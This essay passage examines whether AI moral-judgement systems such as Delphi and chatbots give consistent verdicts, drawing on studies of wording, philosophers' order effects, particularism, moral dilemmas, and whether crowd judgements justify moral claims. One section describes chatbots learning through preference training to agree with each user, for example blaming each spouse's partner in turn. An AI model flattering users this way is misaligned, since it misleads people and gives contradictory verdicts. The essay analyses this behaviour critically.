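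The style of a description may have a similar effect to single words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that a chatty first-person account and a formal third-person one can describe the same events but resemble very different parts of a model's training text. Advice-forum posts probably appeared there alongside users' blunt verdicts, while formal accounts more often appeared alongside careful discussion. This might be why verdicts moved from blaming one person towards blaming everyone or no one when the researchers removed the forum's style, though their experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

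### Facts that the description leaves out

Many short descriptions don't contain enough information for a verdict. "I took £20 from my sister's purse" could describe a theft or an errand. To judge it, a model must in effect guess the circumstances. If c stands for one possible set of circumstances, the probability of the verdict "wrong" is

p(wrong | description) = Σ p(wrong | description, c) × p(c | description)

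where Σ means adding up the results for all the possible circumstances.

Suppose the act is wrong if the sister didn't give permission and fine if she did. If "took" suggests a 60 per cent chance that there was no permission, the most probable verdict is "wrong". If "fetched" lowers this to 40 per cent, the most probable verdict is "okay". Both sentences could describe the same act. Each verdict is a reasonable response to the words, since people do choose words that suit the circumstances, but the two verdicts can't both be true of one act. (A neural network need not perform this calculation explicitly to behave as if it did.)

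Sometimes the question itself is ambiguous. Talat and colleagues note that "Should I do my homework?" may be about what the speaker wants, what would serve the speaker's goals, or what the rules require. They argue that only the last could count as an ethical question. Delphi judged "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" more acceptable than "stabbing someone over a cheeseburger". Talat and colleagues point out that the first phrase could mean that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim is holding it. If the victim is holding it, it is hard to see why the stabbing would be more acceptable.

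A person who heard about the £20 could ask whether the sister had agreed. Delphi could not. Chatbots can, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that the form of the question can make them less likely to do so. Their four models could answer that they needed more information. On the original posts, they withheld a verdict only 0.2 per cent of the time when they had to explain themselves first, and 2 per cent of the time when the instructions were in the system prompt. The researchers had excluded posts on which GPT-4.1 initially gave no verdict, which would lower these figures somewhat. Without instructions, 21 per cent of the models' responses contained no verdict, although some of those probably just gave advice.

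The posts in that study were at least 1,000 characters long, so they left out much less than Delphi's short phrases did. This may partly explain why removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail seldom affected the verdict. But even a long post gives only one side of a quarrel, and a written account may leave out things that would affect people's judgement in person. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose differently when they faced a moral dilemma in virtual reality than when they read about it.

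### Agreeing with the user

Chatbots may also contradict themselves because developers train them on people's preferences between answers. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot may learn to agree with each user.

A weak preference among raters could produce a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose two answers are equally good, except that one agrees with the rater, and raters choose that one 55 per cent of the time. A model trained to predict their choices will score the agreeing answer slightly higher. A chatbot trained only to get the highest score would then agree every time. In practice, developers usually limit how far this training can move a chatbot from its starting point, so the effect should be less extreme.

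A chatbot that agrees with every user will contradict itself, because users disagree with each other. If a husband and wife each describe the same quarrel, the chatbot might tell him that she alone was at fault and tell her that he alone was. Preference training is unlikely to correct this, because raters compare two answers to the same request. A rater who saw only the husband's conversation would not know what the chatbot had told his wife.

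Such systems do seem to give conflicting verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a study in which Cheng and colleagues gave models opposing versions of cases from the same Reddit forum. The models affirmed both perspectives in nearly half of the cases. Some of these responses may be reasonable. Two people who quarrel often give different accounts of what happened, and each may deserve support if their own account is true. Affirming both perspectives is also compatible with thinking that nobody was at fault.

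Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's own results are mixed on whether models simply agree with the narrator. The sentence "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points, when simple agreement should have made models less likely to blame the narrator. Saying that other people blamed the narrator raised that share by 4.3 points, but this could be a sensible response to evidence. The researchers suggest that the models treated self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious.

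When the instructions changed, by contrast, 1,715 verdicts went from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 395 went the other way. These totals cover three alternative formats, including one with no instructions. Some imbalance was likely, because the researchers chose the posts so that half of GPT-4.1's initial verdicts blamed the narrator at least in part, while fewer than 45 per cent of the models' verdicts did so in the full collection. But a ratio of more than four to one fits the earlier finding that chatbots judge narrators more gently when they receive no instructions.

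It is less clear that preference training causes chatbots to side with the narrator. They could also have learned this from ordinary text, because people who reply to a personal story often offer support, and users of this forum judge most posters to be not at fault. Researchers would have to compare the same model before and after preference training to separate the two causes.

### What more data and larger models can fix

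Contradictions that arise because different people happened to label linked cases should become rarer with more data. With the same 55–45 split on eating meat, panels of 101 people would still give contradictory labels to about 26 per cent of pairs, but panels of 1,001 to less than 0.2 per cent. Hiring that many annotators for every case would be very expensive, but a model can get much of the same benefit by pooling the labels of many similar cases, provided it identifies them as similar.

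Ordinary errors should also become rarer as models improve. If errors were independent and accuracy rose from 92.8 to 99 per cent, the chance that ten linked verdicts were all correct would rise from 47 to about 90 per cent. Higher accuracy would reduce only the contradictions that come from failing to match the labels, because a model that matched contradictory labels perfectly would repeat their contradictions.

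Models will probably also come to rely less on particular words, but this depends on which data researchers add. Examples in which "kill" appears but the verdict isn't "wrong" would be more useful than another million in which it is, which would only strengthen the association. Larger models may also be better at using the rest of the sentence. In the test that changed a few words in each moral scenario, Llama-3.1-70B adjusted its ratings more than the smaller GPT-4o-mini did. These models differ in more than size, so the comparison is only weak evidence that size helps.

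More data can make the discursive dilemma worse. Suppose 60 per cent of people think Anna's promise was binding, 60 per cent think nothing excused breaking it, and the two opinions are unrelated. Only 36 per cent will accept both and conclude that she acted wrongly. Three people drawn at random from this population have about a 12 per cent chance of producing the contradiction. A crowd of thousands will almost certainly produce it, and so will a model that perfectly predicts the majority's answer to each question.

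Larger models also can't supply facts the user has left out. They may get better at predicting what usually happens when someone takes money from a relative's purse, but no amount of training data would show whether this sister agreed. The model has to prompt the user for that fact or state its assumption.

There is little reason to expect more training data or larger models to stop chatbots from agreeing with users. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, more comparisons from the same raters will make the scoring model better at predicting that preference. A larger chatbot may also be better at inferring what a user believes, which could make the problem worse. Developers would need to change what they reward, for example by having raters compare the answers a chatbot gives to each side of the same quarrel.

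## Are people consistent, and does a moral view have to be?

In the examples about Anna's promise and eating meat, every annotator was consistent. Real people often aren't, including professional ethicists. This affects the quality of training labels and raises the question of how much consistency we should demand from a moral view, whether a person or a model holds it.

### Philosophers and the order of the questions

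Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that people's judgements of trolley cases like those put to Delphi depend on which case they read first. The order affected professional philosophers about as much as anyone else.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this again on a larger scale in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In one case, someone flips a switch to divert the trolley. In the other, someone either pushes a hiker in front of it or pulls a lever that drops a person onto the track.

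Of the participants who read the switch case first, 24 per cent gave pushing and switching the same rating, compared with 45 per cent of those who read the push case first. Since the order was random, this implies that at least a fifth of participants would have answered differently had they read the cases in the other order. The order affected philosophers no less than other academics. Among professors specialising in ethics, the figures were 26 and 56 per cent, a bigger gap than among other philosophers, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Half of the participants were told to reflect and to consider other versions of the case. They took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much.

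A wish to be consistent may partly explain this order effect. Ratings of the push barely changed with the order, but the average rating of the switch rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second. People who have just condemned pushing seem to judge the switch more harshly to match. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, writes that he and Cushman suspect this kind of motive. If they are right, people trying to treat like cases alike give verdicts that depend on which case they read first.

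Philosophers' verdicts also changed with the wording. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would live, and 79 per cent did when the same options described how many would die. Participants who had already seen a scenario with the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split. It isn't clear why they would do so if they were simply reading "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the two descriptions different.

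This effect is larger than most found in chatbots, but psychologists chose this wording because they knew it affected people. People react less strongly to some other changes. In the comparison by Cheung and colleagues, for example, swapping the "yes" and "no" options made little difference to people.

Whether the order of the cases affects philosophers' principles is less certain. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers who read the switch case first later agreed that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who read the push case first. In the larger study the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, so the effect did not reappear. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that other researchers have confirmed the order effects on verdicts.

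### The same question on different days

The studies of philosophers compared people who saw different versions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, instead asked the same people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared in every session with the patients and their features reordered to make the repetition harder to notice. The main results come from 52 people in the second of two studies.

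People made their own usual choice at least 99 per cent of the time on three easy pairs and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on three hard pairs. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

The figures for hard pairs are high partly because they compare each answer with the person's most frequent one. Given the average and spread of the scores, two answers from the same person to the same hard pair would differ about one time in five, which is a considerable inconsistency.

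People were less consistent when the two patients had similar scores. The researchers calculated these scores by estimating how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained, then adding up the weights for each patient. Haste doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency. On one hard pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds over their unusual answers and 9.1 seconds over their usual ones.

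Some of these people may have been indifferent. If you think two patients have equal claims to a kidney, so that either may have it, you can choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday without changing your view. A forced choice can therefore make a stable view look unstable.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Models of the same person on different days agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on about 73 per cent. Some of this disagreement comes from fitting each model to so few choices, since even models of an artificial judge that always followed fixed rules agreed only 89 per cent of the time. Still, the difference between 80 and 73 per cent is surprisingly small.

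### A change of mind or noise?

Suppose someone judges the same pair of patients ten times and picks each patient five times. If the answers run AAAAABBBBB, the person has probably changed their mind, because five As and five Bs in random order would form two unbroken blocks less than 1 per cent of the time (2 of 252 arrangements). Answers that run ABBABAABAB look more like noise. A stability score ignores the order, so it is 50 per cent in both cases.

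In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in 404 people who completed three to five sessions of choosing which of two patients should get a kidney. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Models fitted to one person's sessions also agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a rank correlation of −0.12). This trend is weak, but pure noise would not produce it, so some people probably did change how they decided.

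People who gave fairly stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 153 people in the least stable group continued to use many features but kept changing how much weight they gave each one.

It is hard to tell which of these changes a model should follow. People who used fewer features may have been tired, which would favour their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, which would favour the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to know people's reasons, as well as their choices, to tell which explanation is right.

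Researchers who collect each label only once can't detect any of this. A label on a hard case may record a choice the annotator would have reversed the next day, and Boerstler and colleagues point out that hard cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line. In the earlier example about eating meat, having the same people label both statements prevented contradictions, but it would not if some of them changed their answers in between. Averaging several answers from each person would reduce noise, but after a real change of mind it would mix the person's current view with one they had given up.

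Unstable answers also limit how accurate a model can be. If an annotator gives their usual answer to a case 86 per cent of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be right 86 per cent of the time, and could do better only by predicting the exceptions. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each person's choices and found that its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group with the least stable answers than for the group with the most stable. The least stable group also used the most features. A model trained on such data may therefore represent people with simple rules better than people who weigh many considerations.

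### Why require consistency?

The main reasons for wanting consistent verdicts don't depend on how common such verdicts are, so it isn't necessarily unfair to expect a model to be more consistent than people are.

Consistency matters partly because contradictory verdicts can't guide action. If a hospital's system reports that patient A must get the only kidney and also that giving it to patient B is fine, staff can't follow both verdicts. They will have to decide some other way, and may just pick the verdict they like. When two verdicts contradict each other, we can also tell that at least one is false without first settling the moral question.

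Another reason is fairness. If two patients have the same medical needs and circumstances, and one is denied a kidney because of how a question was worded, nobody can give that patient an acceptable explanation. This is true even if the judge had no preference between them, because the outcome still matters to the patients.

The philosopher R. M. Hare held that people contradict themselves if they judge two situations differently while admitting that the situations share all their general features. This requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because real situations always differ in some way and anyone can avoid the charge by pointing to a difference. For example, the zoo's giraffe is awesome in one case and perhaps ordinary in the other. An obvious way to find out which differences matter is to consult moral principles.

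### Can a judge do without principles?

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that moral judgement needs principles. According to his view, particularism, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. For example, an activity being fun is usually a reason to do it, but tormenting a classmate seems worse if the tormentor finds it fun.

This pattern is compatible with consistency. Let f be 1 if an act is fun and 0 if it isn't, and let c be 1 if it is cruel and 0 otherwise. Suppose the value of an act is

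v = f − 3c − 2fc

A judge could consistently hold that fun raises the value of a harmless act from 0 to 1 but lowers the value of a cruel one from −3 to −4. A tester who assumed that fun must always count the same way would wrongly call this judge inconsistent.

An opponent could say that the formula is itself a slightly complicated principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* discusses killing in self-defence, where the same dispute arises. Defenders of principles can replace "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence". Particularists reply that the facts of the case, such as that the victim was an aggressor, settle whether the killing was wrong, even when a principle gives the same verdict. They can add that the list of exceptions might never end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*,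 Aristotle already thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part".

Particularism makes it harder to criticise a judge for treating like cases differently. If any feature might matter in some case, someone could claim that the giraffe's awesomeness matters in this one. A particularist can still ask how it makes the theft less bad, and reject the verdict if there is no answer. But I think critics are right that an explanation that applies to only one case would be hard to tell from an excuse.

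Dancy suggested that neural networks could help show how people might classify cases without principles. Long before Delphi, the philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this idea in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* and other work. He trained small networks to classify cases of killing and letting die. These simple recurrent networks process a description piece by piece, combining each new piece with a record of the earlier ones.

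The networks learned to classify cases without being given any rules, which supports Dancy up to a point. But a system can follow a pattern that nobody has written down. In later work, Guarini examined how such a network had arranged cases by similarity. He argued that it was a mistake to treat each feature's effect as depending on the whole situation, and that contributory standards explained the arrangement better. A contributory standard is a principle that a feature counts for or against an act without settling the verdict, such as "killing counts against an act, but other facts may outweigh it".

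Guarini was especially interested in standards short and simple enough for a person to understand. I think this is the right way to frame the dispute, because any trained network computes some formula and so always has a principle in a trivial sense. Particularism is interesting only if no formula a person could understand would give the right verdicts.

The networks also could not review their own classifications. A person who has approved one killing and condemned a similar one can ask what separates the two cases, and may then change a verdict. Guarini considered how people use such contrasting cases to test and revise their judgements, and concluded that particularism may underestimate the role of some principles. Because his networks were small and covered a narrow topic, they show only that some moral classification is possible without stated rules, not that people or large language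 models classify cases in the same way.

### When obligations conflict

Even someone with clear principles may face a moral dilemma, in which they ought to do each of two things but can't do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of Sophie. A guard forces her to choose which of her two children will die, and if she refuses, he will have both killed. She has an equally strong reason to save each child, and both reasons come from the same principle.

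According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross assumed that an adequate moral theory would rule out genuine dilemmas. Ross distinguished a prima facie obligation, which is a reason that other reasons can outweigh, from what a person ought to do all things considered. On this account, Sophie has two prima facie obligations, but not two conflicting obligations all things considered.

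Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that moral dilemmas are real but don't make a moral code inconsistent. She proposed that a set of rules is consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. Suppose you promise to meet one friend at noon and another at one o'clock, but your train is delayed and you can't keep both promises. The rule "keep your promises" is still consistent, because you could have kept both in a world without the delay. The rules "help someone every day" and "never help anyone" are inconsistent, because no one could obey both in any possible world.

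Greenspan (1983) explains Marcus's view with the example of a doctor who ought to save each of two patients but can save only one. The doctor's moral code really does contain two opposing recommendations, so the problem is more than uncertainty about which patient to save. The code can still guide action if it includes a further principle of avoiding such conflicts. A hospital might follow that principle by hiring a second doctor, but the principle is much less help to a doctor who already has two dying patients.

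Marcus's test shows that some conflicts don't make principles inconsistent, but it is easy to pass. "If a friend asks for help, give it" and "if a friend asks for help, refuse" count as consistent, because people could obey both in a world where no friend ever asked.

Her argument matters for anyone counting contradictions in a model's verdicts. In the notation used earlier for the library budget, a dilemma has the form O(A) and O(B), where doing B rules out A. It follows that O(not A). O(A) and O(not A) contradict each other only if we also assume that every obligatory act is permissible. Someone who believes in dilemmas rejects this assumption, because they think a person can face a situation where every option is wrong. A tester who counts the two obligations as a contradiction therefore takes sides in a philosophical dispute.

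The library example remains a contradiction whether or not moral dilemmas exist. Conflict between values such as honesty and kindness doesn't excuse it either. A model could coherently answer that a kind lie leaves something to regret, but not that the lie is both permissible and impermissible.

### Consistent and wrong

Suppose a program always gives the kidney to the patient from a favoured ethnic group. Most people think ethnicity is irrelevant, so to them the program fails only one of the four tests, treating like cases alike, as did the earlier program that required only women to cook dinner. Its designer could reply that ethnicity matters, and accept that he should lose the kidney if he turned out to belong to the other group. His view would then pass all four tests by his own standards. Rejecting it requires a moral premise about ethnicity, which can't be derived from consistency alone.

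Someone might respond that real bigots are seldom consistent. They often justify their views with factual claims, for example that one group benefits less from transplants, and these claims may conflict with medical evidence. This is a good reason to test a view against everything else its holder believes, but the test doesn't work against a bigot who makes no factual claims and simply values one group more.

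Being consistent isn't enough to make a moral view right. "Always choose the younger patient" and "always choose the older patient" are each consistent rules, but they give opposite verdicts, so they can't both be right.

Making a view more consistent can make it worse. If flipping the switch is in fact acceptable, people who condemn it to match their verdict on pushing have replaced a correct judgement with a mistaken one. Schwitzgebel suggests that even if learning about order effects made philosophers' answers more stable, those answers might still miss the moral truth.

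### Which kinds of consistency does each view require?

Particularists and people who believe moral dilemmas exist relax some requirements but not others. The table compares the implications of their views with those of the view that every verdict should come from stated principles that never conflict.

| Requirement | Stated principles | Dancy's particularism | Marcus on dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
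| Repeat stability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wording invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logical consistency | Yes, and obligations never conflict | Yes | Yes, but obligations may conflict |
| Like treatment of like cases | Yes, and a principle identifies the relevant difference | Yes, but the difference may matter only in that case | Yes |

On every view, a judge may change a verdict after learning something new or thinking of a better argument, so repeat stability needs an exception for such cases. Wording invariance needs no such exception as long as the facts are the same. Neither particularism nor a belief in dilemmas would justify Delphi's conflicting verdicts on torturing a cat in secret.

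## Can facts about what people judge show what is right?

Consistency can't make a moral view right, so a system that learns from people needs some other support for its verdicts. Agreement is the obvious candidate, but the fact that nearly everyone judges an act to be wrong doesn't show that it is wrong without a further premise, which the judgements themselves don't supply. With that premise, a model that predicted the common judgement would be a guide to right and wrong as well as to opinion.

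### The missing premise

In 1740 the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality kept moving from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second followed from the first. Applied to a system such as Delphi, his complaint becomes a short argument:

1. No valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a normative conclusion.
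2. The labels in a training set, and any statistics calculated from them, are descriptive. They record what people judged.
3. Therefore, no conclusion about what is right or wrong follows from the labels alone.

Philosophers disagree about how strong premise 1 is. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) adopt a modest version from the philosopher Daniel Singer, which covers only "relevantly normative" conclusions. The qualification excludes trivial cases, such as the inference from "grass is green" to "either grass is green or lying is wrong", which gives nobody a reason not to lie.

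The labels can support a verdict if a premise connects the two. One strong premise is that whatever most people judge to be wrong is wrong. This premise makes the argument valid, but it is hard to believe because it implies that slavery was acceptable wherever most people accepted it, and became wrong only when enough of them changed their minds.

A weaker version is that the majority's judgement is good evidence of what is wrong. How good depends on how often majorities condemn acts that really are wrong, compared with acts that aren't:

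odds after = odds before × P(majority condemns | wrong) / P(majority condemns | not wrong)

Suppose majorities condemn 80 per cent of wrong acts and 20 per cent of acceptable ones. Learning that most people condemn an act then multiplies the odds that it is wrong by four, so a probability of 50 per cent rises to 80 per cent. If majorities condemned half of the wrong acts and half of the acceptable ones, their opinion would not be evidence either way. To find out which case is closer to the truth, we would have to know which acts are wrong, and we can't learn that from a survey of opinion. So even the weaker premise, that majority opinion is evidence of what is wrong, rests on a moral claim.

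Kim and colleagues consider a different connecting premise, that machines ought to have our values no matter what. They accept that this would bridge the gap, but point out that the same problem then arises for the premise itself, because we can ask what facts justify it.

### Predictions that work as verdicts

The gap is no problem for someone who only wants to predict opinion, which Jiang and colleagues say is their aim. They add that anyone who wants to treat Delphi's answers as rules for everyone to follow needs further arguments, which they don't offer. But Talat and colleagues regard any system that issues moral verdicts as normative. They cite the designers' descriptions of the training data as a moral textbook for machines and of Delphi as able to "reason about equity and inclusion", and observe that descriptive models don't require textbooks or make decisions.

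The designers' comparison of Delphi with opinion surveys is only partly convincing. A survey reports what percentage of people in a country hold a view, and few readers would mistake that for advice. Delphi's "it's wrong" leaves out who thinks so and how many do. The designers could have avoided this by making Delphi answer "most American crowdworkers would call this wrong". Talat and colleagues would then want the method compared with the surveys, experiments and fieldwork that social scientists already use.

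Delphi's designers also judged it by a moral standard. They combined 213 descriptions of people with 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, producing about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output contradicted 1.3 per cent of them, and the designers counted every contradiction as evidence of bias. But if many Americans are prejudiced against poor people, a model that predicts this prejudice describes their opinions accurately. Its verdicts are wrong only if everyone ought to have these rights.

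Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate Delphi by prescriptive standards because they consider these the best available, and they note that the Declaration excludes the opinions of people who support slavery. They say their aims are mainly descriptive, with some allowance for correcting social bias. Excluding supporters of slavery is surely right, but the reason for doing so is moral.

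Some of the disagreements may not show prejudice. The statement that people from North Korea have the right to something can be false as a report about North Korea, even if they should have that right. When the designers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", Delphi disagreed with only 0.2 per cent of the statements.

A prediction can also become normative through its use. Jiang and colleagues report that other researchers used Delphi to steer a program away from harmful actions in a text-based game. Delphi's designers used it to pick the most morally positive of several possible sentences as a language model wrote stories. In both cases, a prediction of crowdworkers' judgements determined what another program did. Calling the prediction descriptive doesn't explain why the program should do what crowdworkers approve of.

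### Oxen and marbles

Averaging many people's guesses sometimes gives an accurate answer. Talat and colleagues recall a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close to the true weight. Jiang and colleagues use a similar example, guessing the number of marbles in a jar, to explain how their method might be defended by someone who believes in objective moral truth. They suggest that combining many moral judgements may converge on that truth.

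Averaging works when people's errors point in different directions. If each guess has a typical random error s and everyone shares a bias b, the average of n independent guesses has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/n

Suppose the random errors are typically 40 kilograms. With no shared bias, the average of 100 guesses is typically off by only 4 kilograms. But if the ox has a thick coat that makes everyone guess 30 kilograms too high, the average will be about 30 kilograms too high, even if many more people take part. Averaging more guesses reduces the random error but not the shared bias.

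Talat and colleagues object that the comparison is a category error, because the weight of an ox has a single answer that anyone can check, and they hold that morality doesn't. But a question can have a single answer that nobody can check by observation, as many questions in mathematics do, so our inability to measure moral truth doesn't prove that there is none. It does mean that we can't establish the reliability of crowds' moral judgements as we did for their guesses of weight, by comparing the average with a scale's reading.

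Talat and colleagues also object that an average view often reflects the status quo. Anti-Roma prejudice is present in much of Europe today and the majority view in some areas, so a model trained on crowdsourced judgements could inherit it. They quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief nearly everyone holds in one age may seem absurd in the next, and give the 19th-century defence of slavery as an example. Societies abandoned such views because some people argued against the majority. A system that turns existing judgements into norms appeals to the majority without giving anyone a chance to take part, which Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy".

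This objection relies on a moral judgement of its own. Talat and colleagues say they believe discrimination against Roma people is unethical, and they are right. But their example counts against averaging only if someone can be justified in holding a moral view that the majority rejects. The example therefore fits badly with any reading of the ox objection that denies that some moral answers are better than others.

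Jiang and colleagues agree that morality changes and say researchers will have to keep updating systems like Delphi. Updating would keep a model in line with public opinion, but a reformer's argument would affect its verdicts only after it had persuaded enough of the people who label the data.

### When majorities are reliable

Delphi gives a verdict on each case instead of an average of numbers, so a theorem about votes fits it better than the ox does. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered an odd number of judges, n, who vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each judge is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

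P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n, and the sum runs over every k that makes up a majority. With three judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three will be right 21.6 per cent of the time and exactly two of them 43.2 per cent, so the majority will be right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such judges, it will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

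This is a strong defence of learning morality from crowds only if people do at least slightly better than a coin toss. If each of the 101 judges is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time, far less often than any single judge.

We can't tell from the votes alone whether the people voting are reliable. Suppose 60 per cent of people condemn an act. We would expect this result if the act were wrong and each person had a 60 per cent chance of being right. We would expect the same result if the act were acceptable and each person had a 40 per cent chance of being right. We can check guesses of the ox's weight with a scale, but for a moral question we need some other reason to think the judges are competent.

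Shared prejudice can defeat the theorem even if people are right more often than not overall. Suppose a fifth of all questions concern a group that most people are prejudiced against, and on these each judge is right 30 per cent of the time. On the rest, each judge is right 67.5 per cent of the time. The overall figure is still 60 per cent:

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.675 = 0.6

A majority of 101 judges will now be right on almost all the ordinary questions and wrong on almost all those about the disliked group. It will therefore be right about 80 per cent of the time instead of 98, and the harm from its mistakes will fall on the people who already suffer from the prejudice. Adding more judges won't help. The judges aren't competent on the questions about the disliked group, and across all the questions their errors aren't independent, since when one judge is wrong about a question, the others are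 more likely to be wrong about it too.

Copying also undermines independence. If 101 people take their opinion from the same columnist, their vote is only as reliable as that columnist. Crowdworkers who label cases alone can't copy each other's answers, but they may have learned their views from similar parents, schools and media.

Agreement is better evidence when it comes from people with different backgrounds and interests. If slaveholders all think slavery is acceptable, the money they make from it easily explains their agreement. But if people who would gain from a practice condemn it along with those who would suffer from it, self-interest can't explain their agreement. For this reason, it is strong evidence that most societies agree murder is wrong. Delphi's training labels come mainly from educated, white Americans, whose agreement is weaker evidence, especially on questions about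 other groups.

Even if a crowd were reliable, some doubt would remain about how often a model trained on its judgements is right. Raters accepted 92.8 per cent of Delphi's answers. If they judged 90 per cent of all its answers correctly, between 82.8 and 97.2 per cent of the answers could have been right, depending on how the raters' errors were split between answers they accepted and answers they rejected.

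### Whose judgements did Rawls want?

One response to these problems is to choose the judges more carefully. Delphi's designers appeal to Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), which proposed looking for common patterns in people's judgements, and argue that Delphi does on a large scale what he could only imagine. But Rawls strictly limited whose judgements count, and when.

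Rawls counts only the judgements of "competent moral judges". They need normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world and knowledge of the facts of the case. They must be reasonable, which includes looking for reasons on both sides, reconsidering their opinions when they meet new arguments, and trying to allow for their own prejudices. They must also be able to imagine other people's interests and weigh them as carefully as their own. Rawls deliberately left the verdicts people give out of his definition of competence, because he wanted to support principles by showing that competent judges' verdicts fit them. This would be circular if people counted as competent only when they accepted the principles.

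A competent judge's verdict counts only if it is also "considered". The table compares Rawls's conditions for a considered verdict with the data used to train Delphi.

| Rawls's condition | Delphi's training data |
|---|---|
| Someone has carefully looked into the facts | Workers usually saw a sentence or two |
| Everyone concerned has had a fair chance to give their side | Forum posts and letters gave only the writer's side |
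| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably a familiar and fairly easy one | Many cases were real and most were familiar, but writers invented others |
| The judge has nothing to gain or fear from the verdict | Largely met |
| The judge feels certain | Nobody selected labels for certainty |
| Competent judges agree on similar cases, at different times and places | Most rules had a single rater |
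| The judge doesn't consciously derive the verdict from ethical principles | Writers for *Moral Stories* began with a stated norm |

Rawls wrote that only judgements meeting his conditions are of any concern. Some of Delphi's labels might meet them. He thought that ordinary people could have moral insight, so crowdworkers aren't disqualified for lacking expertise, and much of the training data consists of the easy, familiar cases he preferred. But nobody checked which workers and labels met the conditions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that critics have questioned the competence of the judges in this kind of research, but reply that the method still reliably describes patterns of moral judgement.

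That reply protects the descriptive claim but weakens the appeal to Rawls, who contrasted his procedure with a psychological or sociological study of moral judgements. He was looking for principles that could justify verdicts. The restrictions give some reason, independent of the verdicts, to expect the judges to be right, and without them the procedure would only survey people's opinions.

Rawls's procedure ends with an "explication", a set of general principles that an ordinary competent person could apply to each case and reach the same verdict as the judges. Delphi also doesn't produce an explication, because its 11 billion parameters aren't principles anyone could apply. Jiang and colleagues suggest that machine learning could help people find patterns in large collections of judgements. That would be closer to Rawls's aim, but someone would still have to state the patterns as principles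 and test them.

Even for the finished procedure, Rawls claimed only that if reasonable moral principles exist, principles that fit competent judges' considered verdicts would probably come close to them. This claim again relies on the weaker connecting premise, that judgements are evidence, but Rawls gives a reason for it. The judges have qualities, such as knowledge and open-mindedness, that help people find things out in other subjects, and they have the sympathy for others that he thought fair decisions require.

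O'Neil says in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* that the philosopher R. M. Hare accused Rawls of relying on intuition and making morality subjective, and that Peter Singer accused him of subjectivism and relativism. O'Neil replies that Rawls relies only on judgements about which competent judges agree, and that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational way to justify principles. O'Neil also argues that every moral theory must appeal to a moral consensus at some point. This seems right, or nearly so, since an argument has to start from premises its audience accepts. But it supports starting from shared judgements, not accepting every verdict that most people give.

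Talat and colleagues object that a normative system built from conflicting judgements would contradict itself. Rawls's approach answers this objection because, as Jiang and colleagues reply, only the finished theory has to be consistent. Scientists also start with conflicting measurements and resolve the conflicts through better sampling or better theories, and moral philosophers revise conflicting intuitions in a similar way. The reply is correct about moral theory in general, but it doesn't show that Delphi's verdicts are fit to use, because Delphi's training has no step at which anyone decides which of two conflicting labels to give up. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies in the way these theories require.

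### Imitation and the naturalistic fallacy

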